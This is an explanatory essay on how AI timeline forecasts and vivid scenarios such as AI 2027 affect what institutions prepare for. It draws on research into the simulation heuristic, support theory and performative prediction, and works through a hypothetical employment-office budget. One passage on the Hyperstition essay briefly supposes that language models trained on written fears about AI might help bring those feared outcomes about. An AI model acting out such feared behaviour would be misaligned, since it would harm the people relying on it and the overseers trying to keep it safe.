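# How forecasts of AI shape which futures people prepare for

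## What AI forecasts are and how they could steer preparation

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Researchers, companies and prediction platforms publish them as dates, as percentages and as detailed stories about the coming years. Ministries, firms, schools and individuals read them partly to decide what to prepare for. Nobody has the money to prepare for everything, so a forecast that draws attention to one future can change how much people prepare for others.

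A hypothetical regional employment office spends $10 million a year on help for people who lose their jobs in a recession, courses for firms that are slowly adopting AI, and a backup system in case a cyberattack stops benefit payments. Its director then reads a detailed scenario in which AI systems do most programming by 2028 and most other office work soon after. Her budget stays the same, so she has to decide whether to set up retraining for several thousand clerks and, if so, which existing programmes to shrink to pay for it.

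Arguments about the influence of AI forecasts tend to rest on three claims. The first is that a vivid forecast makes other futures seem less likely and leads people to prepare less for them. The second is that people interpret the same forecast in incompatible ways. The third is that people cite forecasts to support conclusions they had already reached.

### Forecasts, scenarios and timelines

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is or when someone expects it to happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert (half the panel answered higher, half lower) expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030.

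A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a well-known example. Publications often combine scenarios with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes several levels of AI progress by 2030 and reports an expert panel's forecasts under each. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Neither number indicates how likely rapid progress is, but a reader who remembers only the 500,000 could easily mistake it for an unconditional forecast.

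A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give a median year, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. Some instead give a modal year, the single year they think most likely. A modal year can still be improbable, because a forecaster who spreads her probability over three decades might give it only a 10% chance.

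Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a system could replace accountants, lawyers and engineers alike, not only write software. Forecasters' exact definitions vary a good deal, and the dates below depend heavily on them.

Preparation means money, staff, plans, laws or skills that people commit in advance to a possible future. The employment office is preparing if it hires five trainers this year for layoffs it expects in 2028. A speech by its director about those layoffs is not preparation, though it may lead to some.

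### From publication to budget

Several steps separate a published forecast from the five trainers. Someone at the office reads the forecast, or more likely a news story about it, and forms an idea of which event the forecasters predict, how likely they think it is, by when, and under what conditions. She then adjusts her beliefs about several futures at once. She picks a few of the futures she considers possible and plans for those, since an office of that size cannot write a plan for each. The office moves money and staff only after she has chosen.

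The belief step affects several futures at once because probabilities have to add up to 100%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts divided their expectations for AI's impact by 2040 among historical comparisons. On average they put 35% on an impact like that of electricity, 24% on one like agriculture and 11% on one like the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for anything smaller. An expert who raises one of these figures has to lower another. So some loss of belief in other futures is unavoidable, and it is correct if the forecast contained good evidence.

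Crowding out is a narrower effect, in which people prepare less for other futures because one future has gained attention. It can happen at the belief step, if the director comes to think a recession is less likely only because she has been thinking about AI. It can also happen one step later, if she thinks a recession is as likely as before but leaves it off the list because the retraining plan filled the agenda of every meeting.

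Readings of a forecast diverge earlier, when people work out what it claims, and even publishers can get this wrong. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. Its report then presented those shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist who feels certain that the moderate scenario will fit best may still expect 20% of her colleagues to pick the rapid one, so her 20% doesn't estimate the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* include credit to a writer called titotal for a full account of the error, and thanks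 to the institute for revising both the report and the post.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, points out that two people can accept the same forecast and act differently. A government official may worry more about security and a venture capitalist more about lost innovation, so they may plan for different things even when they agree on what the forecasters claimed.

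When people use a forecast as justification, the decision comes first. The director has wanted a bigger retraining programme for years, so she chooses the budget she wants and then looks for a forecast that supports it. To an outsider, her request may look exactly like one that a forecast prompted.

### How far current forecasts differ

If the director is careful and looks up several timelines, she will find central dates from 2027 to 2050. These dates are for events that differ more than she would expect from the headlines.

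The latest date comes from the expert panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

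"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a slightly wrong summary, because the 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Across all cases, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it moves the date several years later, which would matter to a planner.

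Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can enter predictions, has a much earlier date. In the autumn of 2026 its roughly 1,900 forecasters had a median of November 2030 for the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the criteria. One unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who try to unmask it fail to tell it from a human;
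- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria, had a median forecast of September 2027.

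Different definitions of AGI may partly explain the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel. The panel's AGI must outperform very good professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price, which is far more demanding than passing Metaculus's four tests. However, the Metaculus system must be able to do physical tasks, while the panel's need not. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036, and the panel's equivalent range begins only in 2039, so the two do not overlap. Such ranges are hard to compare because forecasters report different kinds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) converts them to a common 80% interval, sometimes by guesswork.

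The Metaculus median also moves quickly. In June 2026 the median date for the first general AI system was February 2033, more than two years later than in the autumn. An older median from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), taken when about 1,500 people had participated, was April 2030. An office that had tied its plans to the median would have slowed its preparations and then sped them up again, even though the question hadn't changed.

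The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also gives an early date for a narrower event, the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. By August the group reported slightly shorter timelines and made explicit that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the estimates of a model he found too confident.

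One of the group's simpler methods shows how such a date comes about. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so that *u* − 1 is the gain over working without it. The forecasters assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate, and ask when it will reach the level of an Automated Coder:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(*u* at Automated Coder − 1) / (*u* today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That is a little over four doublings and takes about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. But he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's speedup. If today's speedup is 1.04 and the other guesses stay the same, the growth takes over 44 months, until the spring of 2030. The group's full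 model has many more parts and also uses company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. The small version still shows that a precise-looking date can depend on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

The forecasts of an Automated Coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050 could both be right, because they are for different events. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its dates for AGI come after its dates for the coder. Even within one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, however. People with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

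The director also can't just pick the forecasters with the best record. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable, though every group had shortened its estimates. The expert panel has tended to underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, test scores had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was about three and a half hours for both experts and superforecasters. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Such misses are a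 reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they can't be used to calculate by how much.

### Belief, stated preference and actual preparation

There are three kinds of evidence on whether forecasts like these change what people prepare for: beliefs, stated policy preferences and actual preparation. A belief is what someone thinks will happen. A stated policy preference is what someone says a government should do, whether to a pollster or in an article. Actual preparation shows up in budgets, job postings, statutes and course enrolments.

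Beliefs about AI are easier to measure than the choices people base on them. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden about which developments AI would lead to. Computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans were expected by 28.4%, and superintelligent machines beyond human control by 33.9%. It is odd that the second figure is higher, unless some respondents doubted progress in robotics more than progress in machine intelligence. The paper notes that such expectations can influence investment and educational choices, which is plausible, but the survey did not measure those choices. Evidence about them is often only anecdotal. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes high-school students who avoid certain subjects because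 they think AGI will soon make them pointless, and chief executives who choose projects on the assumption that AI will soon do more than it realistically can, but it doesn't say how many people do either.

Even for a sensible person, a large change in belief may not change what she should prepare for, while a small one may. Suppose the retraining programme costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if mass layoffs came. Setting aside other uses for the money, the programme is worth funding whenever the chance of layoffs exceeds 5%. If a forecast raises the director's estimate from 10% to 40%, her decision stays the same. She should start the programme if her estimate rises from 3% to 6%, though a pollster would hardly notice that change. Stated preferences have a further weakness because they don't require trade-offs. A respondent can favour more money for retraining, cybersecurity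 and recession relief in the same questionnaire, while the director has to take the $1 million from something else.

To show crowding out, a researcher has to look at preparation for the futures that the forecast left out. More money for retraining isn't evidence of crowding out if the recession fund is still intact. The cleanest test would be to give a vivid scenario to some offices at random, give the others the same evidence and probabilities without the story, and a year later compare what each group spends on preparing for recessions and cyberattacks. If the first group spends less, the vividness caused the difference, since both groups had the same evidence and probabilities. A fall in the reported likelihood of a recession would be weaker evidence, because it would support only the first link.

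Testing for divergent readings is simpler and doesn't require looking at budgets. A researcher can give several people the same text and ask what event it concerns, what probability its writers give that event, by what year, and under what conditions. If the answers cannot all be correct, the readings diverge. If the answers match but people still want different policies, the cause is their values or their circumstances.

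Justification is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about motive. One approach is to check whether a request changes when the forecast does. An official who asked for a programme because the Metaculus median was 2033 ought at least to reconsider its timing when the median becomes 2030. If the request never changes, the date probably had little influence on it. Some programmes make sense on any timeline, though, and a person who backs one of those for good reasons won't change the request either. Documents that predate the forecast are better evidence. If the director asked for the same retraining money two years before she read about 2028, the forecast cannot have prompted the request, although it may still be why she finally got the money.

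## The theory of how one vivid forecast narrows preparation

The claim that a vivid forecast draws preparation away from other futures assumes that the forecast changes what people believe, and that this in turn changes their spending. Psychologists have theories about how the beliefs change. The effect on spending can mostly be worked out with arithmetic, and the results are less obvious than the claim suggests.

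### Why an easily imagined future seems likely

When people judge how likely an event is, they often try to imagine how it could come about. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that the more easily people can imagine this, the more likely they think the event is. They compared the process to running a simulation model. A person starts from the present situation, imagines how it might develop, and notices how readily it reaches the outcome in question. One of their examples was the chance that the United States would send troops to secure Saudi oilfields within ten years. Nobody has statistics on that, but most people can try to imagine how it could happen, and if they find a way easily, they will probably call it fairly likely.

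Some sequences of events come to mind more easily than others. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a man who dies when a truck hits his car at a junction, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "If only". When the man had taken an unusual route home, many students changed it to his usual one. None had him reach the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would also have saved him. Kahneman and Tversky called a change back towards the normal "downhill" and one that adds something unlikely "uphill". In their account, a good scenario gets from the present to its ending by generally downhill steps, with no large uphill ones.

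They also noted, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility seems to depend much more on its weakest step than on how many steps it has, even though the number of steps greatly affects its probability. Suppose the director of the employment office reads a four-step story in which AI systems take over most programming by 2028, firms then trust similar systems with billing and records, employers in her region lay off clerks instead of giving them other work, and the clerks can't find jobs nearby. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 41% chance (0.8⁴). If the writer adds a fifth step with an 80% chance, in which a large local insurer is the first to close its claims office, the chance of the whole story falls to 33%. But the weakest step still has an 80% chance, and the insurer makes the story easier to picture, so the director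 may well find the longer version more convincing.

A scenario becomes less likely as details are added because of the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that both professional forecasters and students broke this rule when a scenario supplied a plausible cause for an outcome. They suspected that people more naturally judge how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. Similarly, a lawyer who guesses at a motive makes her case seem more coherent to a jury, even though each guess makes the whole case less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible,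 but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

The director's other worries make less compelling stories. Kahneman and Tversky expected the simulation heuristic to favour futures with dramatic turning points and to make people underestimate slow, incremental change. Firms gradually adopting AI would be one example. They also expected people to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A recession could start with a bank failure, an oil shock, a fall in house prices or a trade dispute, and none of these makes a very convincing story. Yet if there are ten independent routes, each with a 4% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 34%, about the same as for the five-step story. Kahneman and Tversky offered both biases as hypotheses and acknowledged that research was lacking.

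### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put judgments like these into a formula. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a *support*, the strength of the evidence for it that a person can call to mind. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

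P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for A. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explained that support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer. Good evidence and easy imagining can therefore both raise a future's support, and the formula treats them alike.

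Describing a possibility in parts generally raises its support. Koehler and colleagues give the example of homicide, which tends to get more support when described as "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". The longer description may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make familiar cases more prominent. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled its perceived likelihood among experienced accountants. The lawyers in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail.

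Splitting an event into a complete list of parts joined by "or" doesn't change its true probability, but each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely, because every step has to happen. Either kind of detail can make the director more confident. A long scenario often has both, such as a list of the occupations that AI will take over and the order in which it will do so.

### Four futures and one vivid story

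Suppose the director is considering four futures, exactly one of which will be her office's main problem over the next five years. For her, mass layoffs caused by AI have a support of 30, a recession 30, slow AI adoption by local firms 20, and a cyberattack on benefit payments 20. The total is 100, so the probabilities are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. She then reads a vivid account of the layoffs, which doubles their support to 60. The support for the other three stays the same, so the total rises to 130.

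| Future | Support before | Probability before | Support after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI layoffs | 30 | 30% | 60 | 46.2% |
| Recession | 30 | 30% | 30 | 23.1% |
| Slow adoption | 20 | 20% | 20 | 15.4% |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 20% | 20 | 15.4% |

The figure for AI layoffs rises from 30% to 46%, and the combined figure for the other three falls from 70% to 54%, although the director has read nothing about those three.

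If the office plans for every future with a probability of at least 20%, its number of plans has fallen from four to two. The director's estimate for a cyberattack has fallen by less than five points, but she has stopped preparing for one. The example is somewhat contrived. Slow adoption and the cyberattack began exactly at the cut-off, so any extra support for AI layoffs would have pushed them below it. With a cut-off of 15%, all four futures would have stayed on the list. With the 20% cut-off, the recession would also drop off if the support for AI layoffs rose above 80. Still, an office that uses a cut-off is quite likely to have some futures close to it.

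A second vivid story wouldn't necessarily help. If someone wrote an equally gripping account of a recession and doubled its support to 60, AI layoffs would fall back to 37.5%, but slow adoption and the cyberattack would also fall, to 12.5% each. The original probabilities would return only if all four futures got such an account. Until then, people in this model would underestimate the futures that nobody had written stories about.

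The table assumes that the director weighs all four futures side by side. In practice she might ask only whether the AI layoffs will happen, and treat the other three as "something else". Koehler and colleagues expected people to discount the alternatives in that case, and to discount them more when the main possibility has strong support, because people then spend less effort thinking about what "something else" contains. They modelled the weight on the alternatives as

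w = 1 − b × s(A)

where *b* is a positive constant, and found that this fitted their experiments well. With an invented value of 0.005 for *b*, the director gives the other futures 85% of their full support before the story and 70% afterwards. Her probability for AI layoffs then goes from 34% to 55%, a bigger jump than in the table.

The same model also gives a reason to doubt crowding out. If the director judged each of the four futures separately against "something else", her answers would add up to about 111% before the story and 115% after it. Koehler and colleagues pointed out that when one probability rises, others have to fall, but support for one future can rise without reducing support for the rest. Some information makes several futures easier to believe at once. A story about AI could easily do this, since rapid automation might also cause a recession or help criminals attack the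 payment system. The director might then raise her estimates for all of them.

The table also holds support for the other three futures constant, but *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, an experiment with a simulated bicycle race, found that people systematically violated the assumption that support for one possibility is independent of its rivals. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reported that the probabilities people assign to two complementary possibilities can add up to more or less than the 100% that support theory implies. The example shows how a vivid story could lower belief in other futures, but a real director's estimates could change quite differently.

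### Share and amount

*What Comes to Mind* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) models a person who judges a hypothesis using only the limited information she happens to recall. The model can account for some conjunction errors and several oddities in the demand for insurance, which is a form of preparation. Something similar may happen in organisations. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* that familiarity can make some futures vivid and comfortable for an institution, and so give them more influence than the evidence warrants.

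However, a future that gets a smaller share of the money doesn't always get less money. Suppose the director divides the office's $10 million in proportion to her probabilities. The three other futures get $7 million before the story and $5.4 million afterwards. But the regional government may have read the same story and decided to give the office more. If the budget rises to $13 million, the other futures get 54% of that, which is about $7 million again. If it rises to $15 million, they get $8.1 million, more than before the story. The budget has to rise by 30% for them to break even because the total support rose by 30%.

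Under this rule, crowding out happens only if beliefs shift and the budget grows too little to make up for it. A rule with a cut-off can leave some futures with no money at all. Suppose the office has 130 units but spends them only on the two futures still above 20%, again in proportion. AI layoffs get 87 units and the recession 43, so preparation for a recession has gone up. Slow adoption and the cyberattack get nothing, and a bigger budget won't change that while they stay at or below 20%. A government can double an office's budget within a year, but the director still has limited time to read plans and make decisions.

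Budget lines are misleading because some preparation serves several futures. Suppose the total budget stays at 100 and the story leads the director to spend about 16 more units on preparing for AI layoffs. The director might spend them on caseworkers who can handle a surge of claims, and who would be just as useful in a recession. Recession preparation then loses 7 units of its own but gains the use of these 16, so the office is arguably better prepared for a recession than before. It is worse prepared for a cyberattack, because that budget falls by nearly 5 units and caseworkers can't pay anyone while the payment system is down. If the director instead spent the 16 units on courses designed only for clerks whom AI has replaced, the office would be worse prepared for a recession too.

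### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far, we have assumed that the chances of the four futures don't depend on what people believe or do. But a forecast can change those chances by changing what people do. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely, and a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can make itself true. Depositors who hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

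An AI forecast could make the future it describes more likely or less likely. If investors believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, they may pay for data centres and researchers that bring it closer. *Hyperstition*, an essay on the reactions to *AI 2027*, quotes a comment in which Saffron Huang of Anthropic accused *AI 2027* of making its own scenario more likely, even though its authors say they don't want that scenario to happen. The essay also considers a stranger possibility, that language models trained on people's written fears about AI could help bring those fears about. Its author takes this possibility seriously but doubts that people could steer a very intelligent system towards a good outcome by choosing its training text. But a forecast that criminals will use AI to shut down benefit payments may persuade the employment office to install a backup system that keeps the payments going.

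*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Police may patrol an area where crimes are predicted and deter them. The paper evaluates a prediction on the outcomes that follow once people have acted on it. A prediction is "performatively stable" if it is still the best one for the conditions it has helped to create.

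The cyberattack can illustrate this with invented numbers. If nobody prepares, there is a 60% chance that an attack will stop payments. Every 10 points in the published forecast prompt enough defensive work to cut that chance by 5 points, so

actual chance = 60% − 0.5 × published forecast

A forecaster publishes a 60% chance of a harmful event, which prompts so much preventive work that the chance drops to 30%. If she then publishes 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. Publishing 45% brings it to 37.5%, publishing 37.5% brings it to about 41%, and the series settles at 40%, the only forecast that is still correct after people react to it. If each additional point in the forecast cut the chance by more than one point, her forecasts would swing more and more widely instead of settling.

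Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how a predictive model's errors are measured, repeatedly retraining the model on new data converges if the world doesn't react too strongly to it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a suitably adjusted form of retraining can converge even when the model's influence is very strong, provided the data contain a stable signal. These results don't carry over easily to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can keep revising the date, but AGI arrives only once, so they never get a series of outcomes to learn from.

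Scoring a self-fulfilling forecast on accuracy can reward exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with convenient numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, since 70% plus a fifth of 25 points is 75%. A forecast of 83% raises the chance of heads to only about 77%, so it is off by more than six points, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because it has made the coin more predictable.

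Forecasts that prompt prevention are difficult to score for another reason. Suppose the forecaster publishes 60%, the office installs its backup system, and payments never stop. The backup may have prevented a failure, or there may never have been much danger. Counting the forecast as a miss could penalise her for a useful warning, but counting it as a success would let anyone whose prediction failed claim that the warning had prevented the disaster.

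Scoring the forecast fairly requires knowing how it assumed people would respond. If the forecaster had written "60% if the office has no backup", someone could check that figure against similar offices without one. Counting attempted attacks would also help, because the backup may not affect them much. A forecast about the whole world has no comparison group, so the earlier steps may be all that anyone can check. Apparent failures can also weaken later warnings. A director who has acted on two warnings and seen nothing happen may ignore the third. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) mentions a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so change how strongly people respond.

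Self-fulfilling forecasts also make it harder to judge in hindsight whether narrowing preparation was justified. If a forecast of early AGI brings AGI closer, people who stopped preparing for slower progress will look right afterwards, even if the evidence they had at the time didn't support their decision.

### Warranted and unwarranted narrowing

In a rival account of the four futures, the director does nothing wrong, because a good forecast *should* lower her belief in the other futures. Suppose that instead of reading a story, she learns that several insurers in neighbouring regions have replaced most of their claims clerks with AI systems. Suppose also that she would be twice as likely to see this news if AI layoffs were coming as under any of the other three futures. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, she should double the weight of AI layoffs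 and leave the other weights unchanged. The probability of AI layoffs then rises from 30% to 46% (60 out of 130), and the combined probability of the other futures falls from 70% to 54%.

The vivid story produced these same numbers, so we can't tell from them alone whether she has made a mistake. That depends on how much evidence the story contained. If it contained only enough to multiply the weight of AI layoffs by 1.2, their probability should rise to 34% and the probability of the other futures should fall by four points, to 66%. If she lowers the other futures to 54%, the extra 12 points are unwarranted, because they come only from the story's vividness.

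Even if she changed her probabilities only as much as was warranted, slow adoption and the cyberattack would each fall to just under 19% and drop off a list with a 20% cut-off. The problem would then be the cut-off rather than her beliefs, since the backup system may well be worth its cost at 19%, or even at 15%.

Vividness can also correct an earlier mistake. Perhaps the director gave AI layoffs a support of only 30 because she had never been able to picture them. Kahneman and Tversky observed that describing intermediate steps can make an outcome seem more probable when the route to it isn't obvious. If the route is real and she had overlooked it, she has learned something. Pendleton and colleagues worry about climate futures that don't affect decisions because nobody can think them through. They want scenarios concrete enough for institutions to use, but they also want people to judge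 a scenario's coherence separately from the evidence for it and to prepare for several plausible pathways.

A specific forecast is also often more useful. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be worth more than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. The director can do more with "insurance clerks first, starting in 2027" than with "some disruption to office work". Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people break the conjunction rule because they prefer informative statements. They didn't think this fully explained it, since people also break the rule when making numerical estimates and choosing between bets. The director can value the story for being specific, but its specificity gives her no extra reason to believe it.

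She might also have good reasons to concentrate on AI layoffs without changing her beliefs. If a dollar spent on retraining clerks prevents far more harm than a dollar spent on the other futures, most of the budget could reasonably go to AI layoffs even at a 30% probability. Some arguments for concentrating on early AGI similarly depend on how much good the preparation would do as well as on how likely early AGI is.

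## Laboratory experiments on imagined futures

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether picturing a future makes it seem more likely. In a typical experiment, one group imagines an outcome, a second group imagines a different outcome or nothing, and both then judge how likely the first outcome is. Neither group receives new evidence, so if the experimenters assign people to groups at random, a difference between their judgments that is too large to be due to chance must come from the imagining.

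### Imagining one outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. This is a little odd, since a team earns the invitation by winning, but perhaps an invitation is easier to picture than a season's total.

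Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Earlier researchers had suggested that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people find causes for it. But the students who explained the outcome gave about the same answers as those who only imagined it, so a scenario might raise a reader's estimate even if it gives no reasons.

Carroll's experiments compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the difference could have come from either group or both. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes research with a better comparison, in which people who imagined or explained an outcome thought it more likely than people who had done neither.

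Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, also recorded what people did afterwards. Interviewers went door to door, telling some residents about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. Residents who imagined the benefits rated their likelihood of subscribing at 4.53 on average on a rating scale, compared with 3.37 for those who only heard about them. When they later had the chance to subscribe, 47.4% of those who had imagined the benefits did so, compared with 19.5% of the others.

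That effect is large but imprecisely estimated. The percentages are consistent with groups of 38 and 41 people. If those were the group sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points.

Subscribing to cable is unusually close to preparation, because the residents committed money to a future they had imagined. However, imagining the benefits of cable also made people want it more (5.26 against 3.83). It changed their own plans but didn't make them more likely to think that cable would become popular. This result may not carry over to the director of the employment office, because people don't want mass layoffs. The same researchers did find a similar effect on beliefs with an unpleasant event, when people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

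Imagining an event repeatedly may add to the effect. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* (Gaesser, 2013) describes an experiment by Szpunar and Schacter in which people imagined future social events, such as a job interview or a first date. The events seemed more plausible after people had imagined them several times, especially if the images were detailed, easy to form and emotionally intense. The same might happen to the director if four speakers at a conference describe the same AI scenario. If all four got it from the same article, she learns nothing new after the first talk, but the layoffs may seem more likely to her by the fourth.

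Imagining an outcome can also make it seem *less* likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it caused hard-to-picture ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture ones thought they were less likely to catch it. Those students seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that it was improbable.

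This suggests that a scenario can backfire. The director can easily imagine clerks losing their jobs one department at a time. It is much harder to imagine AI systems transforming the global economy within months, and if she tries and fails, she may come away more sceptical than before, even though her failure reflects the limits of her imagination much more than the likely course of the economy.

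In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They took his claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. So a vivid story can also help people take seriously an alternative to the future that everyone is already discussing.

### Longer stories and missing causes

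In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

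This breaks the conjunction rule, since the analysts gave the combined event more than three times the probability of one of its parts. Each analyst saw only one statement, so the result avoids a common objection to experiments like this, which is that people may interpret the shorter statement as "suspension *without* an invasion". That could be less likely than the longer statement, but the analysts had no reason to read it that way.

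Because of the same design, no single analyst contradicted herself. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. The invasion story may have inflated the higher estimate, or the analysts who read about the suspension alone may have overlooked Poland and estimated too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but the probabilities were so small that this is hardly evidence either way.

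In another of their experiments, students bet on sequences of results from a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if their sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Most students bet on the longer sequence, even though the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, points out that confusion about the word "probability" can't explain this choice, because the students only had to try to win the money.

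People make this mistake much less often when asked about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit each description. A publisher could present a scenario this way. If 30 of 100 imagined futures contain mass layoffs, readers can more easily see that at most 30 contain mass layoffs that begin with insurance clerks.

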